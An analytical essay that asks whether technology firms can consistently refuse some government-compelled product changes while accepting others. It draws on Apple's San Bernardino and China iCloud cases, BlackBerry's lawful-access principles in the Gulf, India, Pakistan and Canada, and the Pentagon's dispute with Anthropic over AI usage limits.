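# Whether a firm can consistently refuse some government-compelled product changes while accepting others

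## Compelled product changes and what consistency means

In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple refused to obey a United States court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Two years later, according to The Daily Star's *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears*, Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, along with the encryption keys, to a data centre in China to comply with Chinese law. Can a firm consistently refuse some of the product changes that governments demand while accepting others?

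Police ask technology firms for access to phones and messages, regulators order them to take down posts or apps, and governments have more recently begun to demand changes to artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most firms accept some of these demands and refuse others. Critics usually make one of two different complaints, either that the firm is a hypocrite or that it keeps its principles only until it has too much to lose. Assessing either complaint requires knowing what the government asked for, what it would have changed, and what "consistent" means.

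### Orders, conditions and threats

A compelled modification is a change to a product that a government orders, or obtains by threatening a penalty, a ban or the loss of a contract. The definition excludes changes that a firm makes because its customers want them and changes that an official requests without such a threat.

The iPhone case began when a federal court in California ordered Apple to "bypass or disable the auto-erase function", which can wipe a phone after too many wrong passcodes (eWeek, *Apple CEO Rejects Court Order to Create iPhone Backdoor*, 2016). The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that The Intercept (2016) described as a way to make a company take extra steps to help carry out an earlier lawful request, here a search warrant. Such an order names one firm, which can contest it in public.

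A statute applies to every firm in an industry. The Chinese rules that Apple cited required Chinese companies to operate cloud services for Chinese citizens and the data to stay in China. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) identified the new operator of iCloud in China as Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a state-owned company. In practice the rules worked much like a licence condition, which requires a firm to make a change in order to do business, because a foreign firm that would not take a local partner risked losing the market.

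Under the United Kingdom's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister may give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to be able to give the authorities access when they serve a warrant. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, consult the operator, weigh the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users, and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" that it applied itself. The operator, which may be a foreign company, must comply, and neither it nor its staff may disclose that the notice exists without the minister's permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it.

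Governments are also customers and can write their demands into contracts. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026; the Pentagon now uses that name). Under that standard, a supplier may not forbid any use that the law allows.

Finally, a government can simply threaten a firm. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, listed three threats that the Pentagon had made to Anthropic, the AI developer he runs: to remove its models from military systems, to designate it a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act. Any large customer could threaten removal, but only a state could make the other two threats. A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding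 that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. It also lets the government stop its contractors and subcontractors from using the product, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The Defense Production Act lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts (quoted in Lawfare), and the government used it in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper.

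The definition counts the loss of a contract as compulsion, partly because a government can threaten to end a contract while also making threats that only a government can make, so the firm cannot respond to one without considering the others. One might object that a customer who walks away compels nobody, and Amodei himself accepted that the department may choose its contractors.

### Keys, weights, filters and terms

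Much of the older argument concerns encryption. With end-to-end encryption, only the users hold the keys, so the provider cannot read what it stores or carries. According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, health records in iCloud can be decrypted only on the customer's own trusted devices. Apple also encrypts photos, but by default it keeps the keys in its data centres, so it can restore the photos for a customer who has forgotten a password, and could also decrypt them for the police. Turning on the optional Advanced Data Protection setting raises the number of end-to-end encrypted categories from 15 to 25. It is easy to misjudge which data is end-to-end encrypted. Under the default setting, messages stored in iCloud are end-to-end encrypted only until the customer switches on iCloud Backup, because the backup then contains a copy of the message key and Apple holds the key to the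 backup.

Key custody means who holds the keys to encrypted data and in which country, regardless of where the data is stored. In 2014 Apple put Chinese users' data on servers belonging to the network operator China Telecom, and told Fortune (2014) and others that China Telecom could not see the content. The keys stayed in the United States until 2018, so an official who wanted data from a Chinese user's account had to go through the American legal system. Legal experts told reporters that once the keys were in China, the authorities could use the Chinese legal system instead.

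A new capability is any means of access or control that did not exist until the firm built it, so data the firm already holds does not count. A backdoor is a new capability deliberately built to bypass a product's security. A tool for deleting an app from every phone in one country would be a new capability but not a backdoor.

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who holds a copy can run and alter the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive. It also describes the verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem. A firm that runs a model on its own computers can therefore cut a customer off, but it has no dependable way to take back weights it has handed over. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which is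 sympathetic to the Pentagon's position, argues that a state should for this reason want open-weight models that no supplier can withdraw.

A safety filter is a separate system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and can block them. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the filter can stop the answer even when the model would have written one. Removing the filter does not change the model's weights. A usage policy is a set of contract terms, separate from the software, that state what a customer may not do with the model. For example, Anthropic's policy prohibits using its models to develop or design weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

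"Remove the safeguards" can therefore mean several things. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, separated two demands the Pentagon might make of Anthropic: to supply the same model without the contractual limits, or to retrain the model itself. The legal analysis differs for each. It seems better to count the first as a product change too, because a model sold with a ban on some use is a different thing to buy from the same model sold without the ban, even though the file is identical.

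### What a demand changes

The legal form of a demand is a poor guide to its effect on the people who depend on the product. Sorting demands by what the firm would have to change is more useful for judging that effect.

| Demand | What changes | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over data already held | Nothing in the product | Same as before for users at large; the person under investigation loses privacy |
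| Build a new capability | Someone gains access or control that nobody had | Weaker, for every user if the tool is reusable |
| Remove content or apps | What users can find or install | Stronger or weaker, depending on the item |
| Move encryption keys | Which courts and police can reach the keys | Depends on which government users have reason to fear |
| Add a safety filter | What the model will answer | Stronger or weaker, depending on what the filter blocks |
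| Remove a safety filter or usage limit | What the customer can get from the model | Weaker, often for people who are not the customer |

Handing over stored data doesn't require a product change, but it is the baseline for judging demands that do. In the San Bernardino case, Apple handed over stored data but refused to write software to help unlock the phone. The two sides disagreed about how far the damage from this new capability would spread. The government argued that it would use the tool only in that case, and Apple replied that the technique, once created, would work on any number of devices.

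Removing an app doesn't change the phone's security, but it can make users safer, as with a fake banking app, or make some of them less safe, as with an encrypted messenger.

A firm can truthfully report that its encryption has not changed while its users lose protection, because custody of the keys can change while the cryptography stays the same. Reisinger (2018), in *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data*, reported that Apple told its Chinese customers it would keep the same security protocols and build no "backdoor". That promise is compatible with what the legal experts said about access. Moving the keys could also help users, if it put the keys out of reach of a government those users feared more.

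The word "safety" is most misleading when applied to filters. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require that output align with "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or government authority, according to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). A developer could comply by retraining its model or by adding a filter, which would protect the state from the user. An engineer might build that filter in much the same way as one that blocks nerve-agent recipes, which protects nearly everyone.

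Whether a compelled change protects users is a natural test for phones, but it can miss most of what is at stake when the change stops an AI model from refusing tasks. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, a US federal purchasing agency, released a draft clause under which an AI system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The agency's June proposal pulled back from the draft's sweeping licence for "any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. Under a clause like the March draft, the users are officials, who gain from it. Any loss falls on the people the refusals were protecting, who may be outside the contract altogether.

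Firms can also choose a response between full compliance and refusal. One is a national version, a variant of the product offered to only one country or government, such as iCloud as run by its Chinese operator. Another is withdrawal, which means removing a feature or leaving a market rather than making the demanded change. Apple, for example, stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the United Kingdom but kept it everywhere else. Withdrawal can also leave users with less protection. For British customers without the setting, Apple holds the keys to ten categories of data, including backups, photos and notes.

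### Three meanings of consistency

People who call a firm inconsistent may have any of three things in mind.

People who call a firm inconsistent may mean that it did not give every government the same answer. This meaning is the easiest to check but also the crudest, because it ignores what each government asked for. A firm that obeys every government passes this test, while one that hands over stored email in one country and refuses to build a backdoor in another fails. The test is also hard to apply when one government makes two demands, as when the FBI asked Apple for both stored data and new software.

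Critics who call a firm inconsistent may instead mean that it did not apply the same rule to different facts. Take the rule "we hand over what we have and build nothing new". A firm that follows it will give records to one police force and nothing to another if it holds the keys to the service the first force asks about but not to the service the second asks about. But someone can find a rule to fit almost any set of decisions after the event. "We obey the law wherever we operate", for example, would justify nearly every act of compliance. A rule is a useful test of consistency only if it forbids something, and preferably the firm should have stated it before the demand arrived.

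In the remaining sense, a firm is consistent if its decisions match the reasons it gives for them. Amodei's statement objected to fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance for different reasons. He objected to the weapons mainly because he considered today's systems too unreliable, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to defence. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. If the models became reliable and proper oversight existed, we would expect a firm that meant what it said to drop its objection to weapons and keep its objection to surveillance. Its change of position on weapons would be consistent in this sense, though an observer who compared only its answers would record a reversal.

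Secrecy makes this last test hard to apply. When Apple withdrew its encryption setting in the United Kingdom, SecurityWeek noted that the company did not explicitly say why. A firm under a technical capability notice is not allowed to disclose the notice, so outsiders cannot compare its reasons with its conduct, and its silence is weak evidence of bad faith.

### Consistency and credibility

The complaint that a firm will abandon any limit under enough pressure is about credibility rather than consistency in any of these senses. A limit is credible if others expect it to hold, including the users who rely on it, the government deciding how hard to push, and competitors deciding whether to match it.

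Consistency and credibility do not always go together. A young company that has announced a red line, meaning a use or change it says it will refuse whatever the penalty, has a consistent record if it has never faced a demand to cross that line, but nobody has much reason yet to believe it. A company with a contradictory record may still be believed on one point because going back on it would be hard. An arrangement that makes it difficult or impossible for a firm to go back on a stated limit is a commitment device, and end-to-end encryption can serve as one. Apple could not switch off Advanced Data Protection for British customers who had already enabled it, since it did not have their keys. It could still tell them to switch it off themselves if they wanted to go on using iCloud, so the encryption made a retreat awkward but not impossible.

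Credibility also depends on the size of the penalty, which the firm does not control. In October 2026, after a federal appeals court had upheld the designation of Anthropic, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued in a brief that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes invites a designation. They were taking a side in a lawsuit, and their argument is about incentives rather than how firms have behaved. A heavy penalty could also make a commitment more credible, because a firm that accepts it and keeps its limit has given better evidence of its intentions than any announcement could.

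## BlackBerry and the promise of one standard for every country

In the summer of 2010 the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India each threatened to shut down BlackBerry services unless their security agencies could read more of the messages. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the phones and later renamed itself BlackBerry, responded by publishing a standard it said it applied in every country. RIM published the standard before it finished negotiating with India and five years before it clashed with Pakistan, so outsiders can compare its later decisions with what it promised.

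### Two services under one brand

Companies and government departments used BlackBerry Enterprise Server (BES), software that linked their staff's phones to their own email systems. In a letter to Indian customers, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *RIM speaks out on BB security*, RIM explained that each customer, meaning the employer rather than the person using the phone, created its own encryption key and that RIM never had a copy. Messages stayed encrypted between the customer's server and the phone, so it made no difference which country's data centres they passed through.

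Everyone else used BlackBerry Internet Service for email and BlackBerry Messenger for chat. RIM also encrypted Messenger, but much more weakly. In documentation quoted in Techdirt's *Canadian Law Enforcement Can Intercept, Decrypt Blackberry Messages* (2016), RIM wrote that every device used a "global PIN encryption key" by default (a PIN is the unique code that identifies each handset). According to Motherboard, RIM loaded this key onto every handset during manufacturing, so anyone with a copy could read any message between two consumer phones. In *Decrypting BlackBerry security, decentralizing the future*, Parsons (2010) judged that carriers probably encrypted consumer email only on the radio link to the phone.

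RIM therefore had no key to give a government that wanted corporate email, but it could decrypt consumer messages, much as Apple can decrypt iCloud photos under its default setting.

### The demands of 2010 and RIM's four principles

The Emirati telecoms regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry Messenger, email and web browsing on 11 October. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Some Blackberry Services In UAE and Saudi Arabia To Be Cut*, it said this was because attempts since 2007 to bring BlackBerry into line with its rules had failed. RIM processed messages at its own centres, chiefly in Canada, and the Emirates worried that its courts could not compel RIM to hand over data held there. The government wanted servers inside the country. According to The Express Tribune (2010), it claimed to be asking only for the access that the United States, Russia and other states already had.

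Saudi Arabia threatened to ban Messenger from 6 August. India's home ministry gave RIM until 31 August to provide a "technical solution" for BES and Messenger, and said it would otherwise take steps to block both. Indian law already required service providers to give law enforcement agencies access under certain conditions, including by providing decryption keys, according to RTTNews' *India Sets August 31 Deadline To Resolve BlackBerry Security Issue* (2010).

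Early that month RIM denied that it had ever given one government something "that we have not offered to the governments of all countries", in a statement quoted by RCR Wireless. On 12 August it went further and sent customers an update, which Engadget's *RIM reportedly working with India to avoid BlackBerry ban* (2010) printed in full. RIM said that it limited any access capability it provided to carriers by four principles:

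1. Carriers could use the capability only for lawful access and national security, under the country's own judicial oversight and laws.
2. The capability would allow "no greater access to BlackBerry consumer services" than carriers and regulators already imposed on RIM's competitors.
3. RIM would make no changes to the security architecture of BES, which was the same around the world and for which it could not provide customers' keys.
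4. RIM would maintain "a consistent global standard" that did not include "special deals for specific countries".

RIM had tied access to consumer messages to local law and to what local regulators required of competitors, both of which vary by country. A government with sweeping interception laws could therefore get more access than one with narrow laws, without any special deal. The last item did not promise every government the same access. RIM promised the same result everywhere only for BES.

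An ordinary customer could have missed this. The National's *Full RIM customer statement on BlackBerry security issues* reprinted RIM's earlier August letter. The letter began "Dear Valued BlackBerry Customer", but its promise not to compromise security covered only the "BlackBerry Enterprise Solution".

A promise of no special deals can also help a government, because once a firm makes a concession to one state, others can ask for the same. The Emirates were already making this argument. When RIM reportedly agreed to put a server in Saudi Arabia that the government could monitor, the Associated Press suggested that the deal might set a precedent for the Emirates and India, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Blackberry back in good graces in Saudi Arabia*.

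Neither Gulf state published its terms. The Saudi regulator let Messenger continue, citing progress by the mobile operators, and did not say whether it had a final deal with RIM (*Saudi Arabia To Continue BlackBerry Service*). An official at a Saudi operator told the Wall Street Journal that the regulator "will now be able to monitor communications via messenger services" (The Christian Science Monitor, *BlackBerry caved to Saudi demands*). On 8 October the Emirati regulator declared BlackBerry "now compliant" with its rules and called off the suspension (Emirates News Agency, *All Blackberry services in the UAE to continue to operate as normal*, 2010).

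If the Saudi reports were right, RIM gave access to a consumer service, and none of its principles ruled that out. Without the terms, it is impossible to judge whether RIM kept to "no special deals." A commentary on a University of Toronto site pointed out at the time that RIM called its talks with governments confidential while telling customers that it made no special arrangements in them.

### India: consumer messages yes, corporate email no

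Much more is documented about India. In January 2011 RIM said that it had delivered a way for Indian carriers to intercept Messenger and consumer email, but that it could not do the same for BES. RIM had over one million subscribers in India at the time, according to Governance Now's *RIM solution for message, internet, email services* (2011). Later that year the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that RIM had opened a small facility in Mumbai to handle requests from Indian intelligence agencies. RIM would hand over suspects' messages if it was satisfied that the demand was legally justified, according to The Register's *RIM backdoor access for Indian probers* (2011).

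India was asking RIM for a new capability rather than for stored records. *India's BlackBerry Snooping* (Gallagher, 2013) includes extracts from Indian telecoms department papers in which officials complained that they could not intercept BlackBerry services "in a readable format" and had asked RIM for a way to do so. Officials tested RIM's system in Mumbai in July 2012, then asked for ways to identify the person behind each PIN, read web browsing, match attachments to their emails, and capture delivery and read receipts. When RIM returned for another test that December, it was still working on the interception of web browsing, which it expected to deploy by the end of April 2013.

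In February 2012, before these tests, RIM told Indian customers that its response to India's requirements was "fully consistent" with its principles, according to The Next Web's *RIM confirms it bowed to India's monitoring request* (2012). The claim holds up well for BES. By July 2013 the consumer system was nearly ready for use, but India appeared to have dropped its demand to intercept corporate email (IT World Canada's *India permitted to intercept BlackBerry messages*). Indian agencies would still learn the identities of people using the corporate service, according to ITPro's *BlackBerry gives Indian government "lawful" access to user data*, but RIM's promise to leave the security architecture alone did not cover users' identities.

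India could also get corporate email from RIM's customers, because, as an Indian minister pointed out, the messages sat in readable form on the companies' own mail servers (Governance Now's *Security agencies unsatisfied with RIM's interception solution*). RIM's co-chief executive, Jim Balsillie, had suggested that a country could set up a national registry to which companies would submit their keys (Vanacore (2010), in *BlackBerry CEO suggests route to eavesdropping*). RIM refused to open corporate email itself but did not object if its customers did. It also told Indian customers that "no changes can or will be made" to BES. RIM could not hand over keys that it did not have, but it wrote the server software and could presumably have redesigned it, so the promise depended on RIM's willingness to keep refusing.

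The competitor principle is harder to reconcile with what RIM did. RIM had said it would allow no more access than regulators *already* imposed on others. When it delivered the Indian system, it said only that it had received an assurance that competitors must meet the same standard "if they have not done so already". A year later, The Next Web reported, Indian officials were still trying to get Nokia to set up a local server for its messaging service. India may have given the assurance in good faith, and RIM may have believed it, but this evidence suggests that BlackBerry users were open to interception before users of some competing services were.

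The system could identify handsets officially shipped to India, but RIM withheld the data for other countries' handsets, citing those countries' privacy laws. Indian police could still ask about individual foreign handsets through RIM's public safety office. This fits the promise of one standard, since the data on each country's handsets stayed under that country's own law. Indian officials wanted the worldwide list to help them track messages going from India to other countries. They proposed negotiating for it and also taking over RIM's equipment in Mumbai. A takeover would presumably have left RIM unable to check whether each request was lawful.

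### Pakistan: an exit announced and reversed

In July 2015 Pakistan's telecoms regulator told mobile operators to shut down BES. A leaked notice, described in Citizen Lab's *Pakistan to ban BlackBerry encrypted messaging* (2015), set a deadline of 30 November. BlackBerry (2015) announced that it would leave the country, saying the government wanted to monitor every BES email and message. It acknowledged that the order targeted only BES, but said the demand left it no choice but to leave entirely. The government then extended the deadline by a month. On 31 December Marty Beard, BlackBerry's chief operating officer, announced in *Continuing our Operations in Pakistan* (2015) that the company would stay. He thanked the government for accepting that BlackBerry would provide neither the content of BES traffic nor access to BES servers.

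Pakistan is the clearest case of BlackBerry keeping its promise, and its readiness to lose that market is some evidence of its commitment. The Verge Today's *Blackberry pakistan ends service government* (2015) reported 5,000 enterprise users in Pakistan, plus consumers who would also have lost service, though I would not put much weight on that source. BlackBerry had refused the same demand in India with far more customers at risk, so the small size of the Pakistani market does not explain the refusal. Commercial interest might, since RIM's own principles described strong encryption as "a fundamental commercial requirement" for international business, and corporate customers were paying for it.

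BlackBerry also described its record more broadly than its principles justified. It wrote in the exit announcement that it did not support "back doors" granting "open access to our customers' information" and had never done so anywhere. That may seem inconsistent with its treatment of consumer customers in India, but it is defensible if "open access" means monitoring everyone without a specific legal request. BlackBerry seems to have meant this, because it said in the same post that it was happy to help with criminal investigations. When it announced its return, it did not say what access Pakistan had to consumer messages.

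### Canada: who gave the police the key?

In April 2016 Motherboard and VICE News reported on court documents from a Montreal murder case, which showed that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, had intercepted and decrypted over one million BlackBerry messages between 2010 and 2012. Carriers picked out messages covered by active interception orders and passed them to a police server in Ottawa, which imitated the recipient's phone and decrypted them. The judge wrote that all parties agreed the police had the correct global key.

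How the police got the key remains unknown. They had sent BlackBerry letters asking for help with interception, and an RCMP inspector testified that the company "facilitated the interception process", though he said this could mean only that it shared information. Christopher Parsons, by then at the research group Citizen Lab, told Motherboard that the police could also have extracted the key from a handset or hired a contractor to do it. IT World Canada's *BlackBerry CEO reassures customers of mobile device security* presented it as fact that BlackBerry had handed over the key, which the court records do not establish.

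If the police extracted the key themselves, BlackBerry broke no promise, and the fault lay in a design that gave every consumer phone the same key. If BlackBerry supplied it, the BES promise still held, but the promise of no special deals looks doubtful. To keep that promise, BlackBerry would have had to offer the same key to other governments, and nobody has shown that it did. Supplying the key would also seem inconsistent with BlackBerry's caution in India, where it withheld a list of foreign handsets from officials out of respect for other countries' laws. The key could open consumer messages from any country, although the interception orders limited which messages the police received.

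It is also unclear whether Canada compelled anything. The RCMP told Motherboard that Canada's Criminal Code gave it no specific power to make a third party decrypt messages or develop decryption tools. A defence lawyer called that an overstatement and thought other legal means might exist. If the RCMP was right and BlackBerry did help with decryption, the company did so voluntarily.

John Chen, BlackBerry's chief executive, replied that "we stood by our lawful access principles" and that the case had never involved a BES server (BlackBerry (2016)). He cited the refusal in Pakistan as evidence of balance and did not mention the global key. That month he also said that BlackBerry would help "whenever there is a formal subpoena", according to Fortune (2016). Two years later, BlackBerry (2018) still said that reviewing lawful requests did not mean having backdoors, and called its position "unwavering".

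Specialists already knew about the shared key. Schneier (2016), in *BlackBerry's Global Encryption Key*, called it a stupid design but old news, since reports went back to 2010. The prosecutors in Montreal did not think ordinary customers knew. At a hearing without the defence present, Crown attorney Robert Rouleau told the judge that without BES he was "a dead chicken", and that this was what "we don't want the general public to know".

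## Apple's refusal to unlock the San Bernardino iPhone

In 2016, Apple refused a court order to write software that would help the FBI with a locked iPhone, though it conceded that it could do so. BlackBerry, by contrast, could truthfully tell India that it had no keys to corporate email. The Justice Department responded to Apple's refusal partly by listing what Apple had done for China.

### What the court ordered

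On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer, San Bernardino County, had issued to him. Agents had a search warrant and the county's consent, as the Justice Department explained in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016), but could not get past the passcode. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong guesses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

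On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help. Under the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), Apple's software had to:

1. bypass or disable the automatic erase, whether or not Farook had switched it on;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, through the phone's port or a wireless connection;
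3. add no delay between guesses beyond what the phone's hardware imposed.

A computer could then try one passcode after another until it found the right one. The software would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the operating system and Farook's data unaltered. Apple would code it with the phone's unique identifier so that it would load only on that phone. Apple could also keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send its guesses remotely. The FBI could not install such software itself, because an iPhone runs only software that carries Apple's electronic signature.

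Apple estimated that producing the software the FBI wanted would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government offered to pay, and pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees. Apple objected mainly to the software existing at all.

### Existing tools and new ones

The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue the orders they need to exercise the jurisdiction they already have, as long as those orders fit established legal practice (Lowell Milken Institute, *All Writs Act Handout*, 2016). In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line. Courts have since weighed three factors from that case: how far removed the company is from the matter under investigation, how heavy a burden the order imposes, and whether the company's help is necessary.

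Apple had already given the FBI the iCloud data it held. The phone's last backup was from 19 October 2015, about six weeks before the attack, so anything newer existed only on the phone. Apple argued that the FBI might have obtained a newer backup if it had not changed the password on Farook's iCloud account. The FBI director, James Comey, called that decision a "mistake" when he testified to Congress. The government replied that agents had found the phone switched off, and that an iPhone that has been switched off cannot back itself up until someone turns it on and enters the passcode.

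The two sides then argued over whether any court had ever made a company write software for an investigation. The Justice Department's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) relied on a 1980 ruling by the federal appeals court whose decisions bind California. That ruling upheld an order requiring a telephone company, Mountain Bell, to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016) answered that a technician had done the "programming" on a teletypewriter, and that phone companies "already had and themselves used the tracing capabilities" that the government wanted.

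This argument puts the distinction between stored data and a new capability in legal terms. On this view, a court could make Apple use what it had but not create something new. Apple also argued that Congress had already settled what companies must build when it passed a 1994 statute that bars law enforcement agencies from dictating "any specific design" to providers of electronic communication services. The government replied that the statute did not apply because Apple developed the iPhone's operating system as a software developer, not as a communications provider.

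According to the Justice Department, Apple had for years obeyed court orders to extract data from locked iPhones, without objecting or asking for payment. That ended with iOS 8, the 2014 version of the operating system, which made the passcode part of the phone's encryption. Apple then told customers that it "cannot bypass your passcode". It later changed the wording to say that it "will not perform iOS data extractions in response to government search warrants". Both statements could be true, because Apple had no tool to bypass the new passcode system but could write one that made the passcode easy to guess. The second is more candid because it presents the limit as a choice.

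### One phone or every phone

The government said that the ordered software "simply disarms a booby trap affixed to one door: Farook's." The software would check that it was on Farook's phone before running. If thieves altered a stolen copy to run on another phone, it would lack a valid Apple signature and would not load. Apple also did not have to give the software to anyone. It already guarded its source code and signature, which the government called "the keys to the kingdom", and the government thought Apple could guard this software too.

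Apple engineer Erik Neuenschwander replied that the company writes a single operating system for all devices of a given model and adds a signature specific to each device during installation. Once the FBI's version existed, he said, Apple or "a malicious actor with sufficient access" would probably need only minutes to install it on another phone of the same model.

Both technical accounts can be right. The signature would stop a thief who had the software but could not sign it, but a court that had ordered Apple to sign the software once could order it to sign again. The tool's spread therefore depended mostly on what prosecutors and judges did next, and Apple had good evidence of what they would do. Comey told Congress that the FBI would "of course" go back to the courts in future cases. In its motion to vacate the order, reprinted in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016),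 Apple cited the Manhattan district attorney, who had 155 to 160 devices that he wanted to open, and officials in Sacramento, who had well over 100 more.

The Justice Department did not deny that more requests would follow. It argued that a judge should count only the burden of the order in front of her, as the Supreme Court had done in 1977 even though the phone company was clearly going to face similar orders. That argument may be legally sound, but by making it the department largely conceded that the policy would reach beyond the "one phone" the software was meant for.

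The risk that someone would steal the tool is harder to judge. Apple had kept its signing key secret for years, which supports the government's position. But a tool that engineers use for hundreds of cases is more exposed than one they use once. Susan Landau, a professor who testified before Congress, warned that making its use routine would help "a sophisticated enemy".

Apple worried more about what courts could order next. Its lawyers asked what separated "GovtOS", their name for the ordered software, from "LocationTrackingOS" and "EavesdropOS". If a court could order code that weakened a passcode, they saw nothing to stop it from ordering code that switched on a microphone. The government answered that the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, the other two parts of the 1977 test and judges' own discretion would prevent that. The government also noted that it could seek the source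 code and the signature instead, if Apple preferred, which would require less work from Apple's programmers. Apple called this an implicit threat with "catastrophic" implications for security.

### Code as compelled speech

Apple also invoked the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Apple argued that programmers choose the language, structure and arrangement of their code, and that courts had already held that code can be speech. The company said the order would make Apple write code expressing the government's view of privacy, which Apple opposed, and then sign that code, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous."

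The government replied that courts regularly compel speech, for example from witnesses. It doubted that code written to perform a function deserves the protection given to speech, and said that no audience would ever see this code. It argued that the order at most compelled conduct, removing barriers from a phone, with an incidental effect on speech. It relied on a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold funds from law schools that refused military recruiters equal access. Apple answered that speech does not need an audience to be protected, and that hosting a recruiter is very different from writing "new and unwanted code".

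The speech argument does little to explain why a firm would accept some compelled changes and refuse others, since it would apply equally to an order to repair a security flaw and an order to create one. The two orders differ in whether the firm objects to the message. The firm's convictions also mattered under the All Writs Act, because the Supreme Court had noted in 1977 that using pen registers was "by no means offensive" to a phone company that used them itself. Apple said that building the FBI's software would be offensive to it, while the government said that Apple was protecting a marketing claim. Apple's lawyers replied that none of its 1,793 advertisements since the introduction of passcode encryption had promoted the phone's resistance to police requests. Because Apple's sincerity was in dispute, its conduct in other countries became relevant.

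### The China argument

Apple warned in its motion that it was "only a matter of time before foreign governments demand the same tool." The Justice Department answered that any pressure from foreign law came from Apple's decision to do business abroad, and that the order changed "neither the carrots nor the sticks" available to other governments. It added that the public record "raises questions whether [Apple] is even resisting foreign governments now."

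It gave three examples:

- In the first half of 2015 China asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones, and Apple produced data 74% of the time.
- In August 2014 Apple moved Chinese users' iCloud data to servers owned by the Chinese state.
- Apple sold a modified iPhone in mainland China that used WAPI, a Wi-Fi standard the Chinese government required.

It called the last two "special accommodations" that gave Apple access to "a huge, and growing, market." It also argued that a company that could supply data on thousands of phones to China and other countries could comply with a U.S. court order in the San Bernardino case.

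The compliance rate is the weakest of the three. The Mac Observer's *FBI Court Filing Plays Fast and Loose with Apple Facts* pointed out that Apple supplied some data for 81% of 3,824 American requests in the same period, so by this measure it was more helpful at home than in China. More importantly, these were requests for data that Apple already held, and some may have concerned stolen phones. Apple replied that the figures "had to do with lawful process" and did not involve creating software that weakened its users' security. A firm that hands over data it holds but builds no new software would produce such figures in both countries and still refuse the FBI's order.

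The data move is more serious. According to a press report linked by MacSurfer, Apple's lawyers told reporters anonymously that Chinese authorities could get the data only through an American legal process. That was a good answer in March 2016, when the keys were still in the United States, but not after Apple moved them two years later.

Of the three examples, only WAPI involved Apple changing the phone itself at a government's demand, so it was a compelled modification and the Chinese iPhone was a national version. The same lawyers called WAPI a "trade issue", not a security issue. The Justice Department had cited a report saying that Apple was "presumably" sharing confidential information with Beijing by adopting the standard, but that was an inference. If WAPI gave the Chinese state no access, Apple had accepted a harmless change and refused a harmful one, which is consistent. The Justice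 Department did not show that WAPI gave access, and Apple did not address WAPI by name in the part of its reply brief that dealt with China.

Apple instead made a general denial. Its lawyers wrote that the company had "never built a back door of any kind into iOS", and that the government was wrong about special accommodations. They supported this with a sworn declaration by Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, which they filed together with Hanna (2016), *Supplemental Declaration of Nicola T. Hanna*. Federighi declared, under penalty of perjury:

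- "Apple uses the same security protocols everywhere in the world."
- Apple had never made user data, on the iPhone or in iCloud, "more technologically accessible to any country's government."
- Apple had given no government the source code of its operating system, and officials who review new iPhones receive only an unmodified phone.
- It was his "understanding" that Apple had never worked with any government agency to create a backdoor.

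Federighi could have been prosecuted for a false statement, so his declaration is stronger evidence than a press release. It refutes some cruder charges against Apple. In *Apple Security in China and America*, for instance, Tung accused Apple of a possible double standard based on a rumour that it had given China its source code. Federighi flatly denied having done so.

WAPI is a security protocol for wireless networks, so his claim to use the same protocols everywhere is hard to take literally unless he meant only the protections for data on the phone and in iCloud. His phrase "technologically accessible" also leaves out legal access, which depends on where the keys are.

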